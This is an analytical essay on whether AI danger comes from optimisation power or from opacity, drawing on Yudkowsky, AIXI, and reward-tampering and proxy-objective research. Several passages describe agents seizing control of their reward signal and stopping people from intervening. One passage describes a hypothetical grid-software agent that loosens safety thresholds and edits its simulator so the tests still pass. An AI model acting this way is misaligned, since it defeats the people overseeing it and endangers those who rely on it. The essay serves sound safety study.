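# Opacity and optimisation power as separate sources of AI danger

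## What optimisation power and opacity mean, and how to test which one matters

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually describe a system with two properties. It is a powerful optimiser, meaning that it searches possible actions or designs and finds ones that score very high on some objective. It is also opaque, meaning that its developers have no usable account of how it works, what it aims at or what it will do. The most capable AI systems are now large trained neural networks, which tend to have both properties, so writers often combine them in a phrase like "powerful black box". But a system can have one property without the other. A route planner searches intensively using a method explained in textbooks, while a small neural network that sorts photographs may be hard for its developers to understand but have almost no effect on the world. The remedy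 depends partly on which property the danger comes from, because research that makes AI systems easier to understand reduces their opacity but not their power.

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, give the pairing in its plainest form on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as final.) Their argument has four steps:

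1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make AI systems differently. They start from a random system and modify it over and over in the direction of desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the finished system uses.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
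4. If such systems are powerful, the scale of the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

In steps 2 and 3, opacity raises the *probability* that something goes wrong. Power enters only at step 4, where it raises the *scale* of whatever goes wrong. This division may be too simple, since power might also make bad outcomes more likely and opacity might let them grow for longer before anyone notices. Grace and colleagues leave out both possibilities.

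They list two counterarguments. One is that technology without understanding may not be so rare, because drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of how the drugs work. This counts against step 1, which supports only the claim that the situation is unprecedented. Step 3 compares opaque systems with understood ones, and that comparison can hold however common opaque systems are. Still, drugs are an awkward case for the argument as a whole, because people manage tolerably well with drugs they don't understand by running trials that expose a few patients before everyone else.

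The other counterargument is more damaging. The argument concludes that the risk from AI is unusually high, but an unusually high risk can still be negligible. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a well-understood technology had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, and that opacity made this a thousand times more likely. The chance would still be only one in a million. Showing that AI is a serious risk to humanity, and not just riskier than other technology, requires an absolute estimate of the risk, or at least a reason to think that catastrophic undesired consequences are likely.

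### Optimisation power in bits

"Powerful" in step 4 could mean clever, rich, well connected or merely fast. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed something narrower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wanted to say how small a target a process hits within how large a space of possibilities. His measure takes two inputs: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better by the lights of the optimiser, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation were going on. Take the outcome that the process reached, add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

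$$\text{optimisation power of } x = -\log_2 \Pr(\text{outcome at least as good as } x)$$

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely at baseline, a process that reaches the best one has hit a target covering 1/1,024 of them. That is 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Reaching the second best gives 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. An outcome at rank 512 gives 1 bit, and the worst outcome gives none. Each further bit halves the target. A one-in-a-trillion target is about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky remarks that real optimisation goes far beyond this, since it would take many more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

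When an action has uncertain results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages the score across the possible outcomes. An action with an even chance of yielding 10 bits or 1 bit scores 5.5 bits.

Two limits of this measure matter for arguments about danger. The first is that bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how much it matters. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get into the good half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Yudkowsky imagines the opposite case, a single switch whose setting decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings are equally likely at baseline, forcing the switch takes one bit, the same as calling one coin toss correctly. So step 4 of the black-box argument does not follow from power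 in this sense alone. It also requires the optimiser to be working on something where the stakes are high.

The baseline is the other weak point. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco counts for few bits or many depending on the starting point. The commenter adds that choosing the right default is more or less the whole problem. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers the measure as a standard to reason by. It is good enough for that, because "more powerful" has a definite meaning once the ranking and the baseline are specified.

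Because the measure of optimisation power depends on improbability, it is easy to confuse with opacity. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter asked whether, if optimisation is surprising success, an agent optimises less once somebody understands how it works, and whether a programmer who knows where her own algorithm will end up has to deny that it optimises. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post had taken the same worry to an absurd conclusion, arguing that playing checkers must take no optimisation power because a program now plays it provably correctly. If this were right, the two properties could not be separated, because understanding a system would remove its optimisation power.

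A defender of the measure resolved this in the same discussion by pointing out that the probability in the formula assumes *no optimiser is present*. Understanding the checkers program completely changes what one expects when the program plays, but not how random moves would fare, so the number of bits stays the same. Whether it is useful to describe something as an optimiser does depend on the observer. Yudkowsky grants that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human as having goals, because it could model the regularities of a human brain like the moving parts of a machine.

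Intelligence is different from optimisation power. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky declined to equate intelligence with bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain, and his formula for it is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The sequel, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, makes the efficiency requirement explicit. According to a later summary of it, to speak of intelligence one has to divide optimisation power by the resources used, or by the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. A crude search on an enormous computer can therefore produce more bits of optimisation than a clever search on a small one and still be less intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition, which *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes, also requires breadth, describing intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

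Bits of optimisation also differ from scope of action, which is the part of the world that a system's outputs can affect. Ten bits is the same amount of optimisation on a chessboard as on a national economy. The short essay *Optimization & AI Risk* blurs this distinction by equating the capacity to optimise with how much intelligence, money or power someone has. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* objects to this sort of equation, arguing that power in the real world comes more from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate than from any individual's skill at scheming. A president has power because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and his own talent for optimising has little to do with it. The equation is partly justified, since money and office do let people reach outcomes that would otherwise be improbable, and the bits formula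 counts this as optimisation. A comparison of two optimisers should therefore hold their money, authority and access fixed. Otherwise a mediocre planner with access to a power grid will look like a better searcher than a brilliant planner who has no such access.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

Many later authors start from a definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave while writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that opacity therefore depends on what a particular agent knows, so the same system may be opaque to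 its user and clear to its designer. Zednik also defines "relevant", which Humphreys had left open, by counting an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output.

Taken strictly, this definition sets a very high bar for transparency, since one unknown element makes a process opaque. Humphreys mentions that partial opacity can also be defined, and this is the useful kind for questions of risk. People only need to know enough about a system to answer a particular question, such as whether it will try to disable its off switch.

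People can lack that knowledge for different reasons. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. A court order can end secrecy and a programming course can teach technical skills, but neither helps with the third kind of opacity, which is the kind in step 2 of the black-box argument. It affects even the people who built the system and have access to all its files.

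Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that apply even to skilled insiders with full access. They may know which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), or what happened when the program ran on a certain machine with certain data (run transparency). Creel argues that each can exist without the others. Creel also argues that someone can trace any program line by line and still have no idea what it is doing at a higher level, contrary to Humphreys's hope that breaking a process into understandable steps would yield an understanding of the whole.

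At least five things can be opaque about a system that acts in the world: the code or training procedure, the learned internals, the objective, the plan, and the consequences of the plan. None of these sources gives exactly this list, but their examples show that one item can be clear while an adjacent one is opaque.

*The code or training procedure.* Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, insist that there is nothing mysterious about training a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step to reduce a measure of error, and students in a first course often have to write that algorithm themselves. This is true of the algorithm, but less true of what happens when it runs. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that designers with full access to a training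 run may still not understand how the weights evolve, because the process is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and because it feeds back on itself. They note that researchers have worked hard to explain training phenomena they did not expect from standard views of optimisation. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys also later came to count the details of the updating during training among the things that people do not know.

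*The learned internals.* Anyone with the weights of a small network can, in principle, trace how every artificial neuron responds to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. Creel argues that the observer still wouldn't know why the classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributes. The observer would lack an explanation in terms that a person can reason with.

In a hand-written optimiser, the objective is a line of code. Training a network can involve two objectives. The first is the measure of error that training reduces, which developers write down and anybody can read. The second is whatever the finished network itself steers towards, if anything, which is determined by its learned internals and not written down anywhere. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that is learned, and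 the same distinction applies to objectives.

A method can be clear even when its product is too long for anyone to follow. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem, which says roughly that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbours match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a supercomputer check them, which took over a month. No human can survey the resulting proof, but Duede and Davey emphasise that Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case the machine was working on and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician giving the same job to a neural network, trained on examples until it never makes a mistake in testing. After a minute or so, the network reports that all 1,834 cases check out. This answer may well be correct, but nobody can say how the network reached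 it. A long plan from a transparent planner is opaque in the way the Appel–Haken proof is, because a person can check any step but not all of them.

The consequences of the plan depend on the world as much as on the system, so reading the code won't reveal them all. Creel's example is software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. If the score relies on prior arrests, and the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the software will carry that bias into sentencing, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show it. Humphreys makes a related point about simulations of many interacting agents, which produce large-scale patterns that researchers can find only by running the simulation.

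The black-box argument moves from the claim in step 2 that developers do not understand the learned *internals* to a conclusion in step 3 about undesired *consequences*. This inference is plausible, because someone who knows how a machine works can often foresee where it will fail. But people can also learn a good deal about consequences through testing, as they do with drugs whose mechanisms remain obscure. A defender of step 3 has to explain why testing would reveal less about the consequences of AI than it does about those of drugs.

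### Four combinations

The table sorts systems into four kinds by their optimisation power and opacity. Here, "transparent" means that a competent engineer can read off a system's method and objective.

| | Weak optimiser | Powerful optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | A thermostat that follows one written rule | A program that plays provably correct checkers |
| **Opaque** | A small neural network that filters spam | A large neural network that plans and carries out long tasks |

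The sorting into weak and powerful is based on the bits of optimisation in a single outcome, such as one message filed or one game played, because bits add up across unrelated choices. If a filter files 10,000 messages correctly, and a coin toss would get each one right half the time, the chance of matching its result by coin tosses is one in 2 to the power 10,000, but that doesn't make it a powerful optimiser. The moves in a game count towards one outcome because they have to work together, and random moves would almost never hold a draw against a strong opponent.

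The top right corner has few examples. Checkers is a narrow domain, and it is hard to name a real system that is transparent, powerful and free to act across a wide one, since developers get their most general systems by training networks. This makes it hard to learn from experience which property is dangerous. If nearly every powerful general system is also opaque, its misbehaviour is equally good evidence against either property, just as a patient who always takes two pills together cannot tell which one causes the headache. Much of the debate therefore relies on thought experiments and the structure of arguments.

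### The removal test

One can at least find out which premises an argument depends on by removing one at a time and checking whether, and how strongly, the others still support the conclusion.

The first test is to remove power from Grace and colleagues' argument by striking step 4. The remaining steps show only that AI systems are more likely than well-understood technology to have undesired consequences. That could be true of a spam filter that occasionally discards a job offer. Nothing in those steps concerns catastrophe, so the argument's conclusion no longer follows.

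Without opacity, the argument loses steps 2 and 3, and also step 1, which has nothing left to contrast with. What remains is the claim that *if* AI systems are powerful, their undesired consequences may be catastrophic. This is weaker than the original because it gives no reason to expect undesired consequences. It still supports the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic, but not that AI is more likely to be catastrophic than other technology. Whether the argument needs opacity therefore depends on which conclusion its reader had in mind.

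Someone could fill the gap with a different reason for expecting trouble. *Optimization & AI Risk* does so without mentioning opacity, so its argument doesn't depend on it. It claims that pushing the world hard towards almost any stated goal tends to go badly, even when the goal is one's own. Its example is a superintelligent genie that is asked to keep a person safe and locks them in a white room with soft walls. The genie's objective is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the person wants but leaves part of it out.

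A premise can support a conclusion even if the conclusion still follows without it, for several reasons.

To test which premises matter, one has to remove them together as well as one at a time, because one premise may back up another. Suppose two witnesses each saw the defendant commit the crime, and the jury would convict on the word of either. Removing either witness alone leaves the verdict standing, which wrongly suggests that neither matters, but removing both leaves no case. The same may be true of an argument that gives two separate reasons to expect bad outcomes, that nobody can inspect the system and that its objective is a poor proxy.

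The conclusion may also hold without opacity but with much weaker support. Suppose an argument that includes opacity supports a 20% chance of disaster, and the same argument without it supports 2% (invented figures again). "The risk is too high to accept" might pass the test on both versions, even though opacity accounted for nine tenths of the risk. This is why the test includes "how strongly". The gap may also vary with the power of the system, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

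A fair test of whether an argument needs a premise removes that premise and any others that depend on it. For example, an argument might say that a system is opaque and later that its developers will not notice a problem in time. If we remove only the first claim, the conclusion may still seem to follow, but only because the second claim assumes that the system is opaque.

Deleting a premise is different from denying it. Deleting "the system is opaque" leaves open whether the system is opaque or transparent. In a strict deduction, if the conclusion follows without the premise, it follows for transparent systems too. But arguments about AI risk are rarely strict deductions, and instead concern what is likely for systems of a certain sort. If nearly all powerful systems happen to be opaque, "powerful systems are likely to cause harm" could be true of the whole group and false of the few transparent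 ones. The removal test can't distinguish this case from one where transparent systems are also likely to cause harm. Distinguishing them requires adding transparency as a premise, by supposing an optimiser whose code, objective and reasoning its builders fully understand, and then asking what could still go wrong.

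## How a fully understood optimiser can still do great harm

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines such an optimiser, called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that repeatedly resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. If the user specifies heads and then tosses a coin, they will see heads. The device has no mind, and its user knows exactly how it works.

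The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. If a machine dispenses unknown sums of money, the user could make a reset slightly less likely for larger sums, and would tend to get the largest sum available without knowing beforehand what it was. If the specified outcome is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs, which limits how many bits of optimisation the pump can deliver.

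In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their elderly mother cannot get out of a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset is less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and every wish automatically treats the user pressing it as an extremely bad outcome. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, which avoids the penalty without preventing the outcome they would regret.

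If the user forbids explosions, the mother could instead fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky explains that a human rescuer never considers blowing up the building, because the rescuer wants her alive and can see that the explosion would kill her. The pump uses only her distance from the building. Each patch adds one more human judgement to the wish, and there are very many to add, such as that her health and state of mind matter and that the family dog matters somewhat. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

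The disaster depends on both the wish and how hard the pump optimises for it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and a gas main explosion had a 1 in a million chance of throwing her out. A pump that only had to get her outside would produce the rescue 10,000 times as often as the explosion. A pump that maximised her distance from the building would favour the explosion, because it would throw her further than firefighters could carry her in the same time. Distance is a decent proxy for safety among ordinary outcomes, but strong optimisation for distance selects extraordinary outcomes in which it no longer indicates safety.

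In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about how much information a superintelligence's *objective* would have to contain. An AI that understands exactly what people want could still pursue something else. He rejects the reading, which is common, that the story predicted AI would misunderstand requests. Chatbots have refuted that prediction, since they usually grasp what a person means, but Yudkowsky never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values.

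### An agent written as one equation

The Outcome Pump relies on time travel. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, relies only on impossible amounts of computation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the set-up: the agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. At step $k$, AIXI chooses its action as follows:

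$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be generating the agent's world, and $U$ is the machine that runs it. The last sum covers the programs that fit a given history of actions, observations and rewards. It halves a program's weight for every extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$, so simple explanations count most. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans. It chooses the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, chooses the best next action, and so on until step $m$.

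Nobody can run AIXI, because it has to consider every possible program. But its method fits on one line, including its objective, the bracketed sum of rewards. AIXI still isn't a reassuring design, because opacity is not the only source of danger.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. In the paper's example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can hypothesise either that reward equals the number on the box, as the designers intended, or that it equals whatever number the camera reads.

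The camera has always pointed at the box, so everything the agent has observed fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, because the camera delivers it. An agent that plans to maximise reward then has a reason to take and keep control of the camera, which includes stopping people from removing the paper. The magic box makes the example stronger because it measures the right thing perfectly, so the problem lies in how the measurement reaches the agent.

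Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to get from this ambiguity to disaster:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- Testing one hypothesis against the other is cheap.
- The agent's possible actions are rich enough to include some way of taking over the reward.
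- It can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

None of these mentions opacity. Most concern the agent's ability or its scope of action, and the argument fails if the scope is narrow enough. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, makes this point about AI limited to restricted actions, and adds that internet access could open up many complex ones. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

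The assumption about built-in bias is the easiest for a designer to attack. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had already described designs under which tampering with the reward is not a useful goal for the agent. For example, an agent can judge every possible future by its current reward function. A future in which someone has rewritten that function to give everything the maximum reward then scores badly, because nothing good happens in it by present standards. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other, because AIXI is defined to maximise a signal and the 2019 designs use a different objective. Understanding how the agent works helps a great deal in writing that objective, but the improvement comes from the objective itself, which still has to be a good one.

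The interviewers in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raise another objection, that trained systems may not aim at reward at all, since reward is only the signal that shaped them. This is a reason to doubt that the argument applies to today's neural networks, whose learned objectives nobody has written down, but not to doubt that it applies to AIXI, whose definition states its objective.

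Cohen and colleagues also discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, though they have concerns about each: myopia (planning only for the near future), imitating people, quantilisation (choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best), risk aversion, and inferring the goal from human behaviour. All five work by changing what the agent aims at or how strongly it optimises, rather than by making it easier to understand.

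### A simple goal that nobody can program

AIXI is an example of *unbounded analysis*, which means studying programs that would need an impossibly large computer. This method separates not knowing how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power from not knowing how to solve it on a real computer. Someone with the first kind of ignorance does not yet understand the problem. Edgar Allan Poe was in that position in 1836, when he argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program for perfect chess that searches every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish the search, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion with a practical version, but after 1950 people knew what a chess program had to do.

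By this standard, people did not understand how to give an AI a goal in the physical world. Yudkowsky illustrated the gap with the *diamond maximiser* problem, which is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unlimited computer. He chose diamond because it can be defined, roughly as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, without settling what a good life is. A successful diamond maximiser would still be a catastrophe, because it would have no reason to leave any carbon in people. The exercise tests only whether a programmer can aim a powerful optimiser at a chosen target.

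Rewarding AIXI whenever a sensor detects diamond does not work because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the easiest way to get the reward is to interfere with the sensor. The programmer could instead give the agent an objective about the world itself, such as maximising the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But the agent's model of the world is a huge collection of programs that predict its observations, and nothing in them is labelled "carbon". The best program may describe the world in terms of quantum fields or some undiscovered physics, so the programmer has to specify how to translate "carbon atom" into those terms before knowing which physics the agent will settle on.

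AIXI is also separate from its world, connected to it only by a channel for actions and a channel for observations. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so it can damage its own hardware or rewrite its own code. AIXI's equation cannot represent either event. Adding a term for "the effects of the agent's actions on itself" would not solve this problem unless someone could say how to calculate that term.

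The task may still be possible. Failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists, and most of this work predates modern language models, which handle the word "diamond" competently in many contexts. A developer might therefore skip the definition and use a concept that a network has learned. This could well be the practical answer, but it makes the system less transparent, because nobody has written the learned concept down or knows where its boundaries lie in strange situations. With present methods, objectives that people can read are too crude and capture less of what people mean than learned concepts do.

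### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A clearly written objective can do harm if it covers only part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot maximises it.

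Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Their second theorem covers the cases where it isn't. It requires that, for every level of value, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, a robot given any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring the person down to any given level of misery, provided that the omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the condition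 doesn't hold, the guarantee fails. The condition is fairly natural and is met, for example, if each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses and some technical requirements also hold.

For example, suppose there are two non-negative attributes, $a$ and $b$, whose total cannot exceed 10. The true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, but the proxy is $\sqrt{a}$ alone.

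| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| The robot spends the unused budget on $a$ | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| It moves one unit from $b$ to $a$ | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| It moves the last unit | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the robot is helpful, because it can put the 6 units of unused budget into $a$ without harming anyone. Once the budget runs out, it can increase $a$ only by reducing $b$. The proxy then keeps rising while the true value falls, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

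The person still ends up better off than at the start, with 3.16 against 2.83. The case shows a fall from a peak, as in the first theorem, rather than the unlimited loss of the second, because $b$ cannot fall below zero. The loss becomes unlimited if $b$ can go negative, as a bank balance can, and each attribute $x$ contributes $-e^{-x}$ to the true value instead of $\sqrt{x}$. The start is then worth −0.27, and the helpful stage raises this to −0.14. Taking $b$ down to 0 gives −1. If the robot can push $b$ to −5 and $a$ to 15, the value is about −148, and with $b$ at −10 and $a$ at 20 it is about −22,000. The robot and its proxy are no worse than before, but these larger losses are possible because $b$ no longer has a lower limit of zero.

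Every number in both versions and the rule the robot follows are visible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not attribute the loss to opacity. They treat the robot as a black box only in the sense that their theorems hold whatever route it takes to a higher proxy score, so telling the person the exact route would not change the result. It would warn the person, but how useful that warning is depends on what the person can do about it.

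The paper proposes two remedies, and both can be applied to the example in the table. One is to forbid the robot from affecting the attributes that its objective doesn't mention. The robot then stops at 8 and 2, and the person keeps the true value of 4.24. This is hard in practice because nobody thought of most of the unmentioned attributes. The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. At 8 and 2, the person could switch the proxy to $\sqrt{b}$, wait while the robot moves three units back, and turn the robot off at 5 and 5, where the true value reaches its maximum of 4.47.

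Changing the proxy works only under certain conditions. The robot must not waste resources, since otherwise the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. It must change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and it must not interfere with their ability to adjust its objective. The person also has to see the state of the world and know which attributes currently matter most. Transparency helps with this, but only if people still control the robot and have time to use what they learn.

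### Where the curve turns

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the same rise and fall in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Measuring the true quality of many answers would have required many human judges, so the researchers used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised language models to score well on the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

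They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. For both, they measured the distance $d$ between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Keeping the best of 1,024 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these curves:

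$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ is the early gain from optimising and $\beta$ is the growing penalty. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. A better proxy score mostly means a better answer until the curve peaks, after which the proxy score keeps rising because of the proxy's mistakes.

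These results support the theory only in part. Best-of-$n$ sampling is about as transparent as an optimisation method can be, and it still goes past the peak. But the reward models were neural networks, and a developer with a full account of a proxy's mistakes might have corrected them before optimising. The damage was also only worse text, as judged by another network. The lesson about stopping early is hard to apply in practice, because Gao and colleagues needed the gold model to see the peak. A developer who has only the proxy can read every weight in it and still not know where the peak is, because its position depends on the gap between the proxy and what people want.

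More recent theory explains how a small gap between a proxy and the intended goal can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a slight reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time back in an ordinary state that yields little. The agent can instead stay at the stepping stone and collect an average of $M/20$ per step. Suppose, for illustration, that $M$ is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps. Going for the goal then averages about 0.1 per step and staying put averages 5, so an agent that maximises the average never goes to the goal. A person who read this proxy would see 100 beside the goal and 5 beside the stepping stone, and could easily think the order was right, because the mistake shows up only when one works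 out what the agent will do over a long period.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for a very capable agent. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

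Their definition of catastrophe compares two robots. An untrained humanoid robot knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes, so it falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated objective knows a great deal about the world and rearranges it into something that people would almost certainly hate. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between the values of these two outcomes. On this account, competence makes an agent dangerous, and an agent that flails at random is safe.

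Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ has to contain about the true objective $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\;\Big\|\;\text{Bern}\big(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the product of a KL term and a fraction. The KL term grows as good outcomes become rarer. Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and the spread of the true value when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to people's wishes. The fraction depends on $p_{\text{att}}$, the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. If most good outcomes turn out to be unavailable, the designer has to list many alternatives, roughly $1/p_{\text{att}}$ of them.

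How bad this is depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and each outcome is attainable with a chance of one in a billion, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues get an impractically large number because they suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. If safe outcomes are that rare, their conclusion follows. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't establish that they are large enough.

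The first theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike most of them. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups needed could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be available or unavailable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

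Marklund and colleagues' running example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. This objective would fit in two lines of code that anyone at the utility company could read. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The example is invented, but Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of AI agents that modified software tests to improve their results.

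They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation that together do better than the harmless baseline. This matches the rise before the peak in the 2022 curves. The theorem guarantees that a suitable combination exists, but the designer still has to find it.

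The negative result covers agents that maximise an objective fixed in advance. Current systems mostly run with frozen weights after training and may not be maximising anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues call this an open question. They claim in their abstract that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but this claim is about the objectives, not how the finished systems behave.

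### Replacing the objective

An obvious reply to these cases is that people who fully understood an optimiser could change its objective. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this in *Just Retarget the Search* (2022). He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process that accepts different targets, and internal concepts that match human ones. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find the search process and the concept they want it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intentions, and then connect the two.

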